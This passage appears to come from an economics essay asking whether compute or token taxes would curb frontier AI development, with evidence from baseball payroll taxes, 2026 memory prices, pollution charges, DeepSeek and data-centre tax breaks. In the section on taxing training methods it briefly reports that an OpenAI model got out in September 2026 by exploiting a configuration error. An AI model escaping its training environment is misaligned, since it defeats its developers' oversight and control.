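| 0 per cent | $400 million | $0 | $400 million | $0 |
| 50 per cent | $348 million | $52 million | $400 million | $78 million |
| 110 per cent | $318 million | $82 million | $400 million | $172 million |

In both cases the owner wants only to win, so the difference comes entirely from the budget.

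The Dodgers' accounts are consistent with either a large response to the tax or none. Their payroll for tax purposes was about $430 million in 2026, and the tax added about $180 million, for a total of about $610 million. If they had exactly $610 million to spend and wanted only to win, they would have spent all of it on players without the tax, so the tax cut their payroll by 30 per cent. If their owners would have covered any bill, the tax had no effect on payroll.

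Clubs that spend heavily may not even be sacrificing profit. Large clubs have lucrative television contracts, and the Dodgers also sell a lot of merchandise because of their Japanese star, Shohei Ohtani. If winning brings in enough money, a club that cared only about profit would spend heavily too. Some owners of poorer clubs appear to prefer profit to winning, since they keep the money they receive from richer clubs instead of spending it on better players.

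The other clubs' payrolls offer slight evidence of a response. Sports Illustrated's *How MLB's Salary Cap Proposal Would Reshape All 30 Teams* shows nine clubs above the $244 million threshold in 2026, five of them above $304 million. The Houston Astros and the Texas Rangers both exceeded the threshold in 2025 but were about $9 million and $29 million below it in 2026. Clubs have an extra reason to cut back occasionally, because a year below the threshold returns them to the lowest rate the next time they exceed it. Still, a payroll can also fall because contracts end, and the Atlanta Braves and the Chicago Cubs moved above the threshold in 2026.

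A payroll tax also does little to change the number of players, because each club fills about the same number of places with or without it. The tax mostly changes who employs the best players and how much they earn. Baseball is therefore evidence of whether a rich owner will pay a tax to stay ahead, but not of how far a tax would reduce the total compute that developers use.

The clubs' owners think the tax does not restrain spending enough. They want to cap each club's payroll at $258.2 million from 2028, with a minimum of $180.2 million. Their dispute with the players over this has led to a lockout. On 2026 figures, the Dodgers would have to cut their payroll by $174.9 million, or 40 per cent. The league first proposed a cap for 2027, but in November it offered to wait a year because clubs had too many commitments for the coming season to cut their spending in time, according to Associated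 Press' *MLB proposes delaying salary cap implementation to 2028 in talks with players* (2026). Anthropic's long compute contracts could also prevent it from cutting its spending quickly.

The owners' proposal is also evidence about their motives, because an owner who cared only about winning and had unlimited money would have no reason to support a cap. Reason's *MLB's salary cap fight isn't about competitive balance* (2026) argues that the owners want to limit what they pay players. On 2026 payrolls, however, the cap and the minimum together would raise total pay by about $150 million, because the poorest clubs would have to spend much more. Any saving would have to come later. The majority may instead be trying to restrain a few rivals. Either way, most owners seem to care about money and would spend less on competing if everyone else did too, which is roughly what Hassabis and Amodei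 have said about a pause in AI.

Basketball had already added other restrictions to its luxury tax. Wealthy teams, including the Golden State Warriors, had kept paying very large tax bills, and in 2023 the National Basketball Association agreed new rules with its players. A team whose payroll passes a line called the second apron now loses some ways of acquiring players, such as combining several players' salaries in a trade for one star. According to FanSided, teams have far less leeway than before. An owner who wants to win may be happy to pay another $50 million, but he cannot pay to be allowed to make that trade. The restriction therefore makes it harder for him to win, which is what he cares about most.

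### Motive and budget compared

There is better evidence that an organisation's budget causes a weak response than that its official purpose does. Private nonprofit and for-profit hospitals had different official purposes, but neither had a government to offset its gains and losses, and they responded alike. Government hospitals did have such an owner and responded much less. However, the state firms in Tang's study also had government backing, and they cut their energy intensity almost as much as private firms did.

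Much of this difference probably comes from how sure managers were of what their backers would do. Local governments in California routinely took back what their hospitals gained, so managers could expect to gain little from any extra patient. A Chinese state firm might receive help if it ran into trouble, but a third of managers in Tong's survey reported little or no help, and a manager who is unsure of a rescue still has reason to save energy. Most AI developers are closer to the Chinese firms, since their investors have covered large losses before but have not promised to pay a tax.

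The evidence on motive is weaker, because none of these cases combines a strong motive with a tight budget. The nonprofit hospitals had tight budgets but may have had ordinary aims. The Dodgers' owners may badly want to win, but they are also very rich, and winning brings in more money. Meta is in a similar position, with a founder who cannot lose a shareholder vote and a large advertising business to pay for his plans. Anthropic would be a better test, because it says the stakes are existential and pays for most of its compute out of sales. If Anthropic hardly cut its compute purchases after a tax, and investors had not covered the bill, its mission would be a much more plausible explanation than it is now.

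## Did developers buy less when chips and memory became dearer?

The closest thing to a test of a compute tax came in 2026, when the largest AI companies had to pay much more for the same hardware. Data centres now take about 70 per cent of the world's memory chips, and factories could not keep up with demand. According to TrendForce, a market-research firm cited in Tom's Hardware's *Skyrocketing component prices push Big Tech capex to record $725 billion* (2026), contract prices for DRAM, the working memory in servers, rose about 95 per cent in the first quarter. TrendForce expected them to rise another 58 to 63 per cent in the second quarter, which would bring them to just over three times their level at the end of 2025. It expected prices for NAND, the flash memory that stores data, to rise 70 to 75 per cent in the same quarter.

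A price rise affects a buyer much like a tax does. But memory is only one part of a data centre, so the total bill rose far less than the price of memory did.

### What the companies did

In April, Meta raised its forecast for 2026 capital expenditure from $115–135 billion to $125–145 billion. It attributed the increase mainly to "higher component pricing this year, particularly memory", though Tom's Hardware also mentions the rising costs of land, power and skilled workers.

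On 29 April, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts that the company would invest roughly $190 billion in calendar year 2026, including about $25 billion for higher component prices (Microsoft, 2026). These figures span two financial years because Microsoft's runs from July to June. Hood expected higher prices to account for only about $5 billion of the June quarter's increase in investment, so most of the effect was still to come.

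Microsoft later lowered its capital expenditure forecast to about $175 billion in July and about $170 billion in October, for reasons unrelated to price. In its July call, Microsoft (2026) extended the assumed life of its data centres from 15 to 25 years, which moved many future leases into an accounting category that does not count as capital expenditure. Its underlying plans stayed the same. In October, some of the data-centre capacity Microsoft had arranged to rent arrived late, which pushed the spending into later months, as Martin (2026) reports in *Microsoft’s profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending*. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the September quarter, about 30 per cent more than a year earlier. That sum still included higher memory and storage costs, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*.

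Microsoft expects its spending to accelerate in the first half of 2027. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said in April that capital expenditure would "significantly increase" in 2027. Meta expects to keep investing heavily in AI that year but has given no figure, according to ABC Color's *Meta gana 52.481 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026).

### How the shock compares with a tax

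The four largest spenders planned to invest $725 billion in 2026, counting Meta and Alphabet at the top of their April ranges. A 10 per cent tax on all of it would cost them $72.5 billion, but a compute tax would probably exempt land and buildings. About two-thirds of Microsoft's capital spending in the first half of the year went on short-lived assets, mainly processors. If the other three spend the same share, the same tax on those assets alone would cost the four companies about $48 billion.

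| Buyer | Planned spending, 2026 | Increase due to components | 10 per cent tax on everything | 10 per cent tax on short-lived equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $190 billion | $25 billion | $19 billion | $13 billion |
| Meta (middle of range) | $135 billion | up to $10 billion | $13.5 billion | $9 billion |
| All four | $725 billion | not published | $72.5 billion | $48 billion |

Microsoft therefore absorbed a larger cost increase than a 10 per cent compute tax would have caused, and Meta absorbed about as much as such a tax would have added. A modest tax in the same market would probably have produced a similar response.

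The price shock differs from a tax in two ways. Memory makers keep the money from higher prices and can use it to build factories, whereas tax revenue goes to the government. Buyers may also expect memory prices to fall again, which gives them a reason to postpone purchases that they would not have under a permanent tax.

### An elasticity near zero?

Without the price rise, Microsoft's hardware would have cost $165 billion, so the extra $25 billion is an increase of about 15 per cent. If Microsoft bought exactly what it had planned to buy at the old prices, its elasticity was zero over those months. If the whole increase fell on the short-lived equipment, which made up two-thirds of the $190 billion total, the cost of that equipment rose by about a quarter, from about $102 billion to $127 billion.

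But the $165 billion is what Microsoft's current planned purchases would have cost at the old prices, and those plans may differ from its original ones. If Microsoft had a fixed budget of $190 billion all along, it would have bought $190 billion worth of hardware at the old prices, but at the new prices it can buy only what used to cost $165 billion. Hood could then have given the same two figures even though Microsoft had cut its purchases by 13 per cent.

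| What Microsoft would have bought at the old prices | Fall in quantity | Elasticity (size) |
|---|---|---|
| $165 billion | none | 0 |
| $175 billion | 6 per cent | 0.4 |
| $190 billion | 13 per cent | 0.9 |

Analysts had, on average, expected Microsoft to spend $152 billion, and its purchases would have exceeded that even at the old prices. A large cut hidden by higher prices is therefore unlikely, although an analyst's forecast is a poor substitute for the company's own earlier plan.

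Meta is a better test because it published a planned spending range both before and after prices rose. The middle of the range rose by $10 billion, or 8 per cent, so Meta did not hold to a fixed budget. If higher component prices account for the whole increase, Meta planned to buy the same quantity as before. But the range was $20 billion wide, so a small cut is also possible. For example, higher prices might have added $14 billion to the cost of the original plan, and Meta might have cut $4 billion of purchases in response. Quantity would then have fallen by about 3 per cent after a price rise of about 11 per cent, an elasticity of roughly 0.3.

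There is some evidence that Amazon bought less. In April it kept its spending plan at $200 billion, while Meta and Microsoft were adding money for components. If Amazon's costs rose by 15 per cent, as Microsoft's did, the same $200 billion would buy 13 per cent less. Even the $220 billion it planned from July would buy about 4 per cent less than $200 billion did at the old prices. This is only weak evidence, because Amazon may have allowed for higher memory prices in its original plan, and it also builds warehouses.

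### Demand was rising at the same time

Memory became expensive largely because AI companies wanted more of it, so 2026 is a poor test of whether higher prices make developers buy less.

The profit-led developer from the earlier example, which buys 80 units at $20 each and one fewer for every extra dollar, shows how this can mislead. Suppose stronger demand from its customers adds $10 to the value of every unit, while the price rises to $30. The developer still buys 80 units, but it would have bought 90 if the price had stayed at $20. The price rise therefore cut its purchases by ten, as a $10 tax would have done. An observer who saw only the 50 per cent price rise and the unchanged purchases might wrongly conclude that the developer ignores prices.

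There is plenty of evidence that customer demand rose. Revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew 40 per cent in the year to the March quarter and 48 per cent in the year to the September quarter. Google's cloud revenue was $20 billion in the first quarter, up 63 per cent, and $30.7 billion in the third, double the figure a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft beats expectations fuelled by Azure cloud business* (2026).

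A small amount of extra demand could hide a real response to higher prices. If Microsoft's elasticity were 0.5, a 15 per cent price rise would lower its purchases by about 8 per cent, and demand about 8 per cent stronger than it had planned for would cancel that out. Azure's revenue in the September quarter was about 6 per cent higher than it would have been if growth had stayed at 40 per cent. Some of that difference may reflect higher prices, because Hood said in July that newer contracts took the cost of components into account. But Microsoft could not meet all of its customers' demand, so its revenue understates how much they wanted.

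Buyers of personal computers faced the same memory prices without a comparable boom. In April, Microsoft expected its Windows sales to computer makers to fall by a high-teens percentage, and it attributed about six points of that to computers becoming more expensive as memory prices rose. In the September quarter, sales of Windows licences and devices were 22 per cent lower than a year earlier. ServerNews' *Microsoft опубликовала квартальный отчёт* reports that the chief executive, Satya Nadella, blamed high prices caused by the memory shortage. Only part of the fall can be a response to price, because the end of support for Windows 10 had boosted sales the year before and computer makers had built up stocks that they now had to use.

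If a government announced a compute tax a year in advance, AI companies might buy early, and their purchases would rise before they fell. Computer makers have responded to rising prices this way. In the June quarter, Microsoft's Windows sales beat the company's forecast because computer makers kept buying ahead of further price rises.

### Contracts and queues

Cloud companies had also promised much of their capacity before prices rose. At the end of June, Microsoft had $678 billion of signed business still to deliver, and it expected to deliver about 30 per cent of that within a year. It could not easily respond to higher memory prices by cancelling orders for servers that customers were already waiting for.

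Developers who rent servers are also committed to long contracts. Anthropic has long agreements with Google and Amazon. Herrera (2026) reports in *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* that it must also pay Microsoft at least $44.9 billion for compute between November 2026 and May 2033, or nearly $7 billion a year, whether or not it uses the compute. Its behaviour in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to higher prices over several years.

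A shortage can hide a developer's response to price even without contracts. The small developer in the first example wants seven units at $40 each, but suppose the supplier has only five to sell. If a $10 tax raises the price to $50, the developer still buys all five, because the fifth is worth $60 to it. The tax would have to exceed $20 before the developer bought fewer. A smaller tax doesn't change its purchases, even though it weighs every unit against its price, because the shortage already kept it from buying as many as it wanted.

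Microsoft was in a similar position all year. Hood said in April that the company would remain short of capacity at least through 2026, and in October demand still exceeded supply. More spending alone could not end the shortage. Nvidia, which designs most of the leading AI chips, had reserved more than half of the 2026 capacity for CoWoS, a process the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses to join processors and memory in a single package. Large power transformers took about 128 weeks to arrive.

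Shortages can also make buyers look more sensitive to price than they are. TrendForce cut its forecast for growth in server shipments in 2026 from 20 per cent to 13 per cent, which means about 6 per cent fewer servers than it had expected. If a 15 per cent price rise had caused that drop, the elasticity would be 0.4. But TrendForce made the cut because manufacturers were waiting up to 40 weeks for small chips they needed to finish the servers, not because customers wanted fewer.

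### Who pays when supply is fixed

If factories cannot make more chips, and nobody else wants the ones they make, a tax does not reduce how much compute a developer uses. Suppose 80 units of compute exist and the profit-led developer is the only buyer. The 80th unit is worth $20 to it, so $20 is the highest price at which the seller can sell them all. With a tax of $10 per unit, the developer will still pay only $20 per unit, including the tax, so the seller has to accept $10. The developer still uses 80 units, and the government collects $800, all of which comes out of the seller's margin.

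The result is the same for the mission-led developer, whose leaders would pay an extra $300 per unit. It would pay $320 each for 80 units, of which the seller receives $310 per unit after the tax. The developer's motive makes the seller much richer but doesn't change how much compute the developer uses. A government that taxed either developer would see no fall in quantity, and would be wrong to blame this on the developer's convictions.

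Sellers of AI chips have high margins, so they could cut their prices to offset a tax. Nvidia's gross margin, the part of revenue left after the cost of making its products, was about 75 per cent in its 2025 financial year. At that margin, a chip that sells for $40,000 costs $10,000 to make. If Nvidia cut the price to about $36,400, a buyer who paid a 10 per cent tax would still spend $40,000 in total. Nvidia's margin would fall only to about 72.5 per cent, so it would have no reason to make fewer chips.

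Nvidia might not have to cut its price. A seller with a queue of customers is charging less than some of them would pay, so it can keep its price the same and let them pay the tax. The quantity sold stays the same in that case too. Memory makers, which roughly tripled their prices in six months, are probably closer to charging the most their customers would pay.

Unlike CoWoS packaging, memory can be sold to computer and phone makers instead of data centres, so the supply to data centres is not fixed. If a computer maker will pay $19 for a unit of memory, the manufacturer will not absorb a $10 tax by selling that unit to a data centre for $10. It will sell some of its memory elsewhere, leaving less for data centres. A compute tax could therefore reduce AI's share of the world's memory even if total output stayed the same. Higher memory prices in 2026, by contrast, raised AI's share, because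 all buyers faced them and computer buyers cut their purchases first.

### What changes as supply expands

New factories would give a tax more to act on. Let D be the price response of buyers, in units per dollar, and S the number of extra units that sellers supply for each extra dollar they receive. When the government imposes a tax of t dollars, the seller's price falls by some amount f, so buyers pay t − f more. Buyers then want D(t − f) fewer units, and sellers supply Sf fewer. The two must match, which gives f = tD/(D + S) and:

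fall in units = tDS/(D + S)

With a $10 tax, the outcome depends heavily on S. In the table, the responsive buyer cuts one unit for each extra dollar, while the unresponsive buyer, like the founder in the earlier example who cares less about money, cuts a quarter of a unit.

| Extra units supplied per dollar (S) | Fall in units, responsive buyer | Fall in units, unresponsive buyer |
|---|---|---|
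| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 2.4 |
| No limit | 10 | 2.5 |

When supply is fixed, a tax doesn't reduce the amount of hardware either buyer gets. When sellers can supply any amount at a constant price, the tax reduces the responsive buyer's purchases by four times as much as the other's. A developer's motive therefore makes little difference to the result of a tax during a severe shortage, but a large difference once hardware is plentiful. A trial that began during a shortage would show very little about which kind of buyer a developer is.

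Supply is already growing. Microsoft added about a gigawatt of data-centre capacity in each of the first two quarters of 2026 and expects to double its total in two years. Other parts of the supply chain will take longer to grow, and TSMC does not expect its American packaging plants to produce in volume until 2028. The tax could slow this growth. If sellers expect to lose part of their margin for the next ten years, they may build fewer factories because each one is worth less to them. A compute tax that started in 2027 might not change the number of chips that year but could reduce it in 2030, even if no developer decided to buy less.

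### Electricity, rented chips and researchers

The evidence on a frontier developer's other inputs supports much the same conclusion. Meta faced higher power costs in 2026 and still increased its spending. For many projects, the obstacle is getting connected to the grid, and the International Energy Agency estimates that grid delays could affect about a fifth of planned data-centre projects. A company that has waited two years for a connection is unlikely to use less power because each kilowatt-hour costs a cent more.

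Rental prices for chips should be more informative, because somebody who rents for a month can stop when the price rises. In July, Hood pointed to prices in the spot market, where buyers pay for immediate delivery instead of signing a long contract, as a sign that demand exceeded supply. High spot prices show that somebody values another unit at more than the contract price, but they don't show the buyer's motive. A bank that wants to automate its paperwork and a laboratory that wants to benefit humanity both push the price up.

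Experienced researchers are scarcer than chips because nobody can train one in a year. When Meta offered some of them millions of dollars, the offers mainly moved people between laboratories and raised their pay. A tax on those salaries would probably come mostly out of the researchers' earnings, for the same reason that a tax on scarce chips would come out of the seller's margin.

Microsoft, like Meta, was trying to spend less on other staff. In October it offered buyouts to about 60,000 workers, roughly a quarter of its workforce, though it expected few to accept.

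### What high spending reveals about motive

Microsoft has no controlling founder, and it justified its spending by the return it expected. In October, Nadella said he wanted a broad range of customers rather than "four customers who buy a lot of capacity from you", which he did not consider a business. In the year to June, nearly 90 per cent of Microsoft's cloud revenue came from customers other than frontier developers. Yet Microsoft appeared no more sensitive to component prices than Meta, whose founder says he would rather waste a fortune than arrive late. Continued buying at higher prices therefore does not show whether a company is pursuing profit or its founder's ambition.

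The purchases do set a lower limit on what the hardware is worth to these companies. Microsoft paid 15 per cent more, so it must value even the last server it ordered at the new price or higher. The upper limit, which matters more for a tax, is unknown. That limit may have come closer during the autumn, when Alphabet reported negative free cash flow of $9.1 billion for the third quarter and its shares fell by more than 10 per cent in after-hours trading. Meta's shares rose in the hours after its October results but fell about 7 per cent the next day.

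In 2026 the companies were still short of hardware, so a buyer would have taken whatever it could get, whether or not it was driven by profit. A slump in demand that left chips easy to get would be a better test. Hood told analysts in July that if demand changed, Microsoft could slow its purchases of processors, which arrive fairly quickly. A founder who wanted superintelligence for its own sake would be slower to cut back.

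## Can a tax change how developers build, if not how much?

A developer that would buy the same amount of compute at almost any price may still care what it gets for its money. A founder who wants superintelligence as soon as possible has no reason to waste money that could buy more chips. A government could therefore tax the dangerous ways of building a model and leave the developer to find a cheaper, safer one.

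### A charge that works for any motive

Baumol and Oates (1971), in *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment*, worked out when this succeeds. (Baumol also argued with Galbraith about whether big firms are immune to taxes.) They argued that nobody can measure marginal harm well enough to set a textbook corrective tax. Even a perfect measurement of today's harm would give the wrong rate. If a factory's smoke does 50 cents of damage per unit of output now, but would do only 20 cents once the factory has made the right adjustments, the correct tax is 20 cents. They proposed that the government instead choose a standard, such as a limit on sulphur dioxide in a city's air, and raise a uniform charge on emissions until the air meets it.

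They proved that such a charge meets the standard at the lowest cost. The proof compares a planner with a group of independent firms. The planner knows everything about every factory and wants to meet the limit as cheaply as possible without changing what each one produces. If removing another tonne of pollution costs $10 at one factory and $100 at another, the planner can have the first remove a tonne more and the second a tonne less, which saves $90. The planner keeps making such swaps until the next tonne costs the same to remove everywhere.

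A real government doesn't know these costs. But if it charges every factory $40 a tonne, each one that wants to keep its costs down will remove every tonne that costs less than $40 to remove, and pay the charge on the rest. The next tonne then costs about $40 to remove at every factory, which meets the planner's condition. If total emissions are still above the limit, the government raises the charge.

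The proof doesn't depend on why a factory produces as much as it does. Its owners may want profit, sales, growth, market share or some mixture of these, as long as they produce their chosen output at the lowest cost to themselves. Baumol and Oates cite one case in which Kneese and Bower calculated that uniform charges would have met a water-quality target at about half the cost of direct controls.

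Since the theorem takes each firm's output as given, it predicts that a mission-led developer will build the model it wants in a way that causes less of the taxed harm, not that the developer will build a less capable model.

### Two routes to the same model

Suppose two training methods give the same capability. The riskier one costs $1.00 per unit of capability and the safer one $1.20, so without a tax every developer uses the riskier one. A tax of $0.30 per unit on the riskier method raises its cost to $1.30. A profit-led developer that wants 100 units would now pay $120 with the safer method or $130 with the riskier one. A mission-led developer that wants 1,000 units would pay $1,200 or $1,300, so both developers switch to the safer method.

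So does a developer that spends a fixed $1,200 on as much capability as it can get. Before the charge, it could get 1,200 units. Afterwards it can get 1,000 with the safer method or 923 with the riskier one, and the more its leaders care about capability, the less they will want to give up the extra 77 units. The charge has to exceed the $0.20 cost difference between the methods for developers to switch. At $0.15, the riskier method would cost $1.15, and all three developers would pay the charge and keep using it.

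The example assumes that the government can tell the methods apart. OpenAI's breaches in 2026 suggest that it might, for example, distinguish between training agents on machines with a live internet connection and training them in closed environments. It could charge for each hour of training with the connection open. But the model that got out in September exploited a configuration error, so the government might have treated that run as safe if it had based the charge on the declared set-up.

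Water pollution poses a similar problem. Oates and Baumol (1975) point out in *The Instruments for Environmental Policy* that a charge on waste should ideally depend on how much oxygen the waste uses up, which long-lasting poisons it contains, its temperature and perhaps its volume. Each extra measurement makes monitoring more expensive. A training method can also be dangerous in several ways, and there is no agreed scale for adding them up.

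The two methods must also be equally good in every other respect that matters to the developer. Suppose the safer one takes two months longer and the developer's leaders would pay $0.15 per unit to avoid the delay. They will treat the safer method as if it cost $1.35 per unit, so they will pay the charge and keep the riskier one. A developer's mission can therefore still matter, since a developer that believes it is in a race will pay more to avoid delay. By contrast, leaders who would pay $0.25 per unit to avoid the danger would have chosen the safer method without any charge.

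The tax works only if the developer's budget is firm enough for costs to matter. If its backers promise to cover half of every tax bill, the riskier method costs the developer only $1.15 and is still cheaper. In this example, the tax fails to change the developer's choice once backers cover more than a third of it.

Some evidence suggests that frontier developers watch the cost of what they produce, even as their total spending rises sharply. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* describes a need for "both more compute and more productive compute". In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of its Terra model by 20 per cent and its Luna model by 80 per cent. Willison (2026), in a blog note under the same title, quotes OpenAI's explanation that a third model, Sol, had found calculations that its systems could do in advance, skip or run in parallel. Competition may explain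 part of the price cuts, but OpenAI would be unlikely to look for these savings if it ignored costs.

Baumol and Oates also assume that no firm can influence the price of its inputs or the tax rate. That is reasonable for a thousand factories but not for a handful of frontier developers. If the government keeps raising the tax until it meets a target, each large developer knows that its choices affect next year's rate. It might switch early to keep the rate down, or hold out, hoping the government will abandon the target.

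### When the tax falls on chips

A compute tax makes compute more expensive, so it rewards any method that uses less compute, whether that method is safer or riskier. Such methods include algorithms that get more capability from each chip.

Suppose a developer wants 50 units of capability and gets one from each unit of compute. At $20 a unit, that costs $1,000. It could instead spend $300 on research that raises the capability it gets from each unit of compute by 40 per cent. It would then need only 35.7 units of compute, but the total cost would be $1,014, so the research isn't quite worth doing. A tax of $10 per unit reverses the result:

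| | Compute bought | Cost without the tax | Cost with the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| No research | 50 units | $1,000 | $1,500 |
| Research | 35.7 units | $1,014 | $1,371 |

The developer does the research and buys 29 per cent less compute. A government that counted chips would conclude that the tax had worked, although the model is as capable as it would have been without the tax. If the government later repealed the tax, the developer would still have the better algorithm and could get 70 units of capability from 50 units of compute.

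The tax gives a developer with a fixed budget no new reason to do the research. If the developer has $1,000 in all, the research leaves $700 for compute. Before the tax, it gets 49 units of capability with the research and 50 without it. The tax cuts both figures by a third, to 32.7 and 33.3. In these examples, the developer that responds to the tax by improving its algorithms is one that can raise its spending to reach a fixed goal. A laboratory with a rich parent company or generous investors is more likely to fit that description than one that depends on its sales.

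Research on algorithms needs compute for experiments, and the tax makes those experiments more expensive too. Chips were already scarce in 2026, so developers had strong reasons to economise on them even without a tax.

Efficiency has improved so quickly that the effect of a modest tax could easily be hard to notice against the trend. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that the lowest price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years. At that pace, a tax that raised the price by 10 per cent would cancel out about ten days of progress. But cheaper chips and competition probably contributed to the fall, along with better algorithms. The figure also covers only the price of matching an old model, and the cost of building a new frontier model has not fallen in the same way.

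### DeepSeek's economies

DeepSeek is the best-known example of a developer substituting algorithms for chips. In October 2022 the United States barred the sale of Nvidia's most powerful AI chips to China. Nvidia then designed the H800, a version for the Chinese market with slower links between chips, which remained legal to sell there for about a year. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, according to the model's technical report, released in December 2024.

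V3 has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned, but it uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. DeepSeek also limited how many machines could work on each token, so that less data had to cross the slow links. This reduced its need for fast connections, which the American rules had restricted. V3's full training took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which DeepSeek valued at about $5.6 million.

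This is weaker evidence than it seems that restricting hardware leads to better algorithms, although many people took it as proof. The $5.6 million excludes DeepSeek's earlier research and experiments, as the company states in its report. Dario Amodei argued in a January 2025 essay that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older, at a cost roughly in line with the usual yearly decline. Amodei runs a competitor and favours the export controls, so he had an interest in that conclusion. Still, if he is right about the trend, DeepSeek might have achieved much the same efficiency without the restrictions.

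In July 2024 Liang Wenfeng complained that the chip embargo was DeepSeek's real problem, which also suggests that clever engineering had not made up for the missing chips. With unlimited hardware, DeepSeek might have used the same methods to train a larger model. The American rules also differed from a tax, because DeepSeek could not legally buy the best chips at any price. A 10 per cent tax would give a developer much less reason to redesign its models.

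### When the tax falls on users

A token tax affects a developer through its customers, so the effect depends on how much less they buy when tokens cost more. Demirer and colleagues estimated this with data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software makers can buy access to hundreds of models. Several companies often host the same open-source model there at different prices. When Demirer and colleagues compared hosts of the same model on the same day, a 1 per cent higher price was associated with 1.11 per cent lower token use. A comparison that ignored differences in model quality gave only 0.55 per cent, because better models cost more and also attract more use.

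The higher figure would overstate the response to a tax on every token. A customer can leave an expensive host and get the same model from another one, but switching hosts wouldn't avoid a general tax. Demirer and colleagues say that the elasticity of the whole market is substantially smaller, at least in the short run. It might be larger over several years, since firms take time to decide how much to rely on AI. Some of the measured response also comes from OpenRouter's software, which can choose the host for users and takes price into account.

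Lisk (2026), also using OpenRouter data, estimated an average elasticity of about 0.78 in absolute value for groups of models. The estimate depends on how many potential purchases the market is assumed to contain beyond actual purchases, and it rises to 1.10 when the assumed market is smaller. Both figures again include customers who switch from one group of models to another.

Users responded much more strongly to OpenAI's discounts in the summer of 2026. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compares use before and during a promotion from 27 July to 14 August. (The Jevons paradox is the possibility that using a resource more efficiently raises its total consumption.) For most of that time, Terra cost 60 per cent less than before and Luna 90 per cent less. Daily use of Terra rose to 5.6 times its earlier level and that of Luna to 13.8 times. Use of Sol, which stayed at full price,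 rose by about a tenth.

About three-quarters of the market share that Terra and Luna gained came from OpenAI's competitors, which means that much of the surge was customers switching from other companies' models. All three models were also less than three weeks old when the promotion began, and their use might have grown quickly anyway. When OpenRouter's 50 per cent discount ended, the price of Terra and Luna doubled, yet in the next six days customers used 38 per cent more of them than during the promotion. Growth in demand can outweigh the effect of price over such a short period. The elasticity that matters for a general token tax is probably below 1, but none of these studies measures it directly.

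Prices on OpenRouter also support Zvi's argument that a flat charge favours the most powerful models. According to Demirer and colleagues, users in late 2025 paid an average of $0.17 per million input tokens for translation and $1.40 for search-engine optimisation. A tax of $0.10 per million would raise the translation price by 59 per cent and the search-engine optimisation price by 7 per cent. People using models for translation mostly use weaker ones.

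Developers could also redesign their models to do the same work in fewer tokens. In a separate analysis, OpenRouter followed customers who moved from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. The newer model produced 19 to 34 per cent fewer tokens in reply to longer prompts, but customers' costs still rose by 49 to 92 per cent. A token tax would make such a model slightly more attractive, even if it needed more compute for each token.

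### From lost sales to the training budget

Suppose a developer sells 1,000 batches of tokens at $10 each and spends $4 on compute to serve each one. That leaves $6,000 for training and everything else. If the developer passes on a tax of $1 per batch in full, the price rises to $11.

| Elasticity of users' demand (size) | Batches sold | Left for training and other costs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
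| 0.3 | 970 | $5,820 | $180 |
| 0.8 | 920 | $5,520 | $480 |
| 1.1 | 890 | $5,340 | $660 |

If the developer kept its price at $10 and paid the tax itself, it would lose $1,000. So it does better to pass the tax on in each of these cases, but its training budget still shrinks by 3 to 11 per cent. A developer with no other source of money would have to train less, whatever its mission.

But this assumes that the developer can stop paying for the compute its customers no longer use. Anthropic, for example, has committed to much of its capacity years in advance. With an elasticity of 0.8, a developer bound by such contracts loses $800 in sales and still pays for $320 of compute that it no longer needs for customers and can use for training. If investors make up the lost $800, the developer trains more than it did before the tax. A token tax could therefore speed up frontier development for a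 while, especially during a shortage, when a developer with spare chips has many other uses for them.

### Moving instead of shrinking

Companies can also respond to a tax by building somewhere else. Many American states compete for data centres by exempting their equipment from sales tax. Virginia introduced a limited exemption in 2008 and broadened it in 2010, partly to compete with North Carolina, where Google and Apple had recently chosen to build.

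JLARC, the audit commission of Virginia's legislature, reviews such incentives. Its *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives* (2019) estimates that the exemption was responsible for up to 90 per cent of the economic activity of the data centres that used it. Industry representatives told JLARC that the exemption had been the deciding factor when sites were otherwise similar. Cheap power and fast connections also drew companies to Virginia.

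The 90 per cent figure describes building in Virginia, and national building could respond very differently. Suppose companies plan 100 data centres nationwide, including 40 in Virginia, 36 of which depend on the exemption. If Virginia ended the exemption and all 36 moved to other states, Virginia would lose 90 per cent of its planned data centres, but the national total would not change. If the companies cancelled four of the 36 and moved the rest, the national total would fall by 4 per cent. JLARC's estimate doesn't show which case is closer to the truth. In 2019, however, 28 states had some form of exemption and another five had no sales tax, so a company leaving Virginia had many other states to choose from.

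Even the estimate for Virginia is uncertain. The reviewers had to infer what companies would have done without the exemption. They calculated that it was worth about 21 per cent of the data centres' operating costs over 20 years, then applied a scale that the economist Timothy Bartik had developed from incentives across the country. The scale leaves out other reasons for choosing a site. JLARC acknowledges that nobody can verify executives' motives, and the executives had an interest in describing the exemption as essential. Investment grew as Virginia widened the exemption, but cloud computing was growing at the same time.

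A later comparison would also be difficult, because few data centres now operate without the exemption. Fredericksburg Free Press, reporting on JLARC's 2024 review, says that about 90 per cent of the industry used it and that it saved data centres $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year. The 90 per cent figure does not measure how much activity the exemption caused.

The 2024 review did treat the exemption as a way to control growth within the state. *Comprehensive JLARC study on data centers highlights positive impacts to Virginia economy*, a summary by Virginia's association of counties (VACo), lists letting the exemption expire as one option for reducing the industry's growth and its effects on energy. That might well relieve Virginia's grid, but it would not reduce the risk from a frontier model if the developer trained the same model in Ohio.

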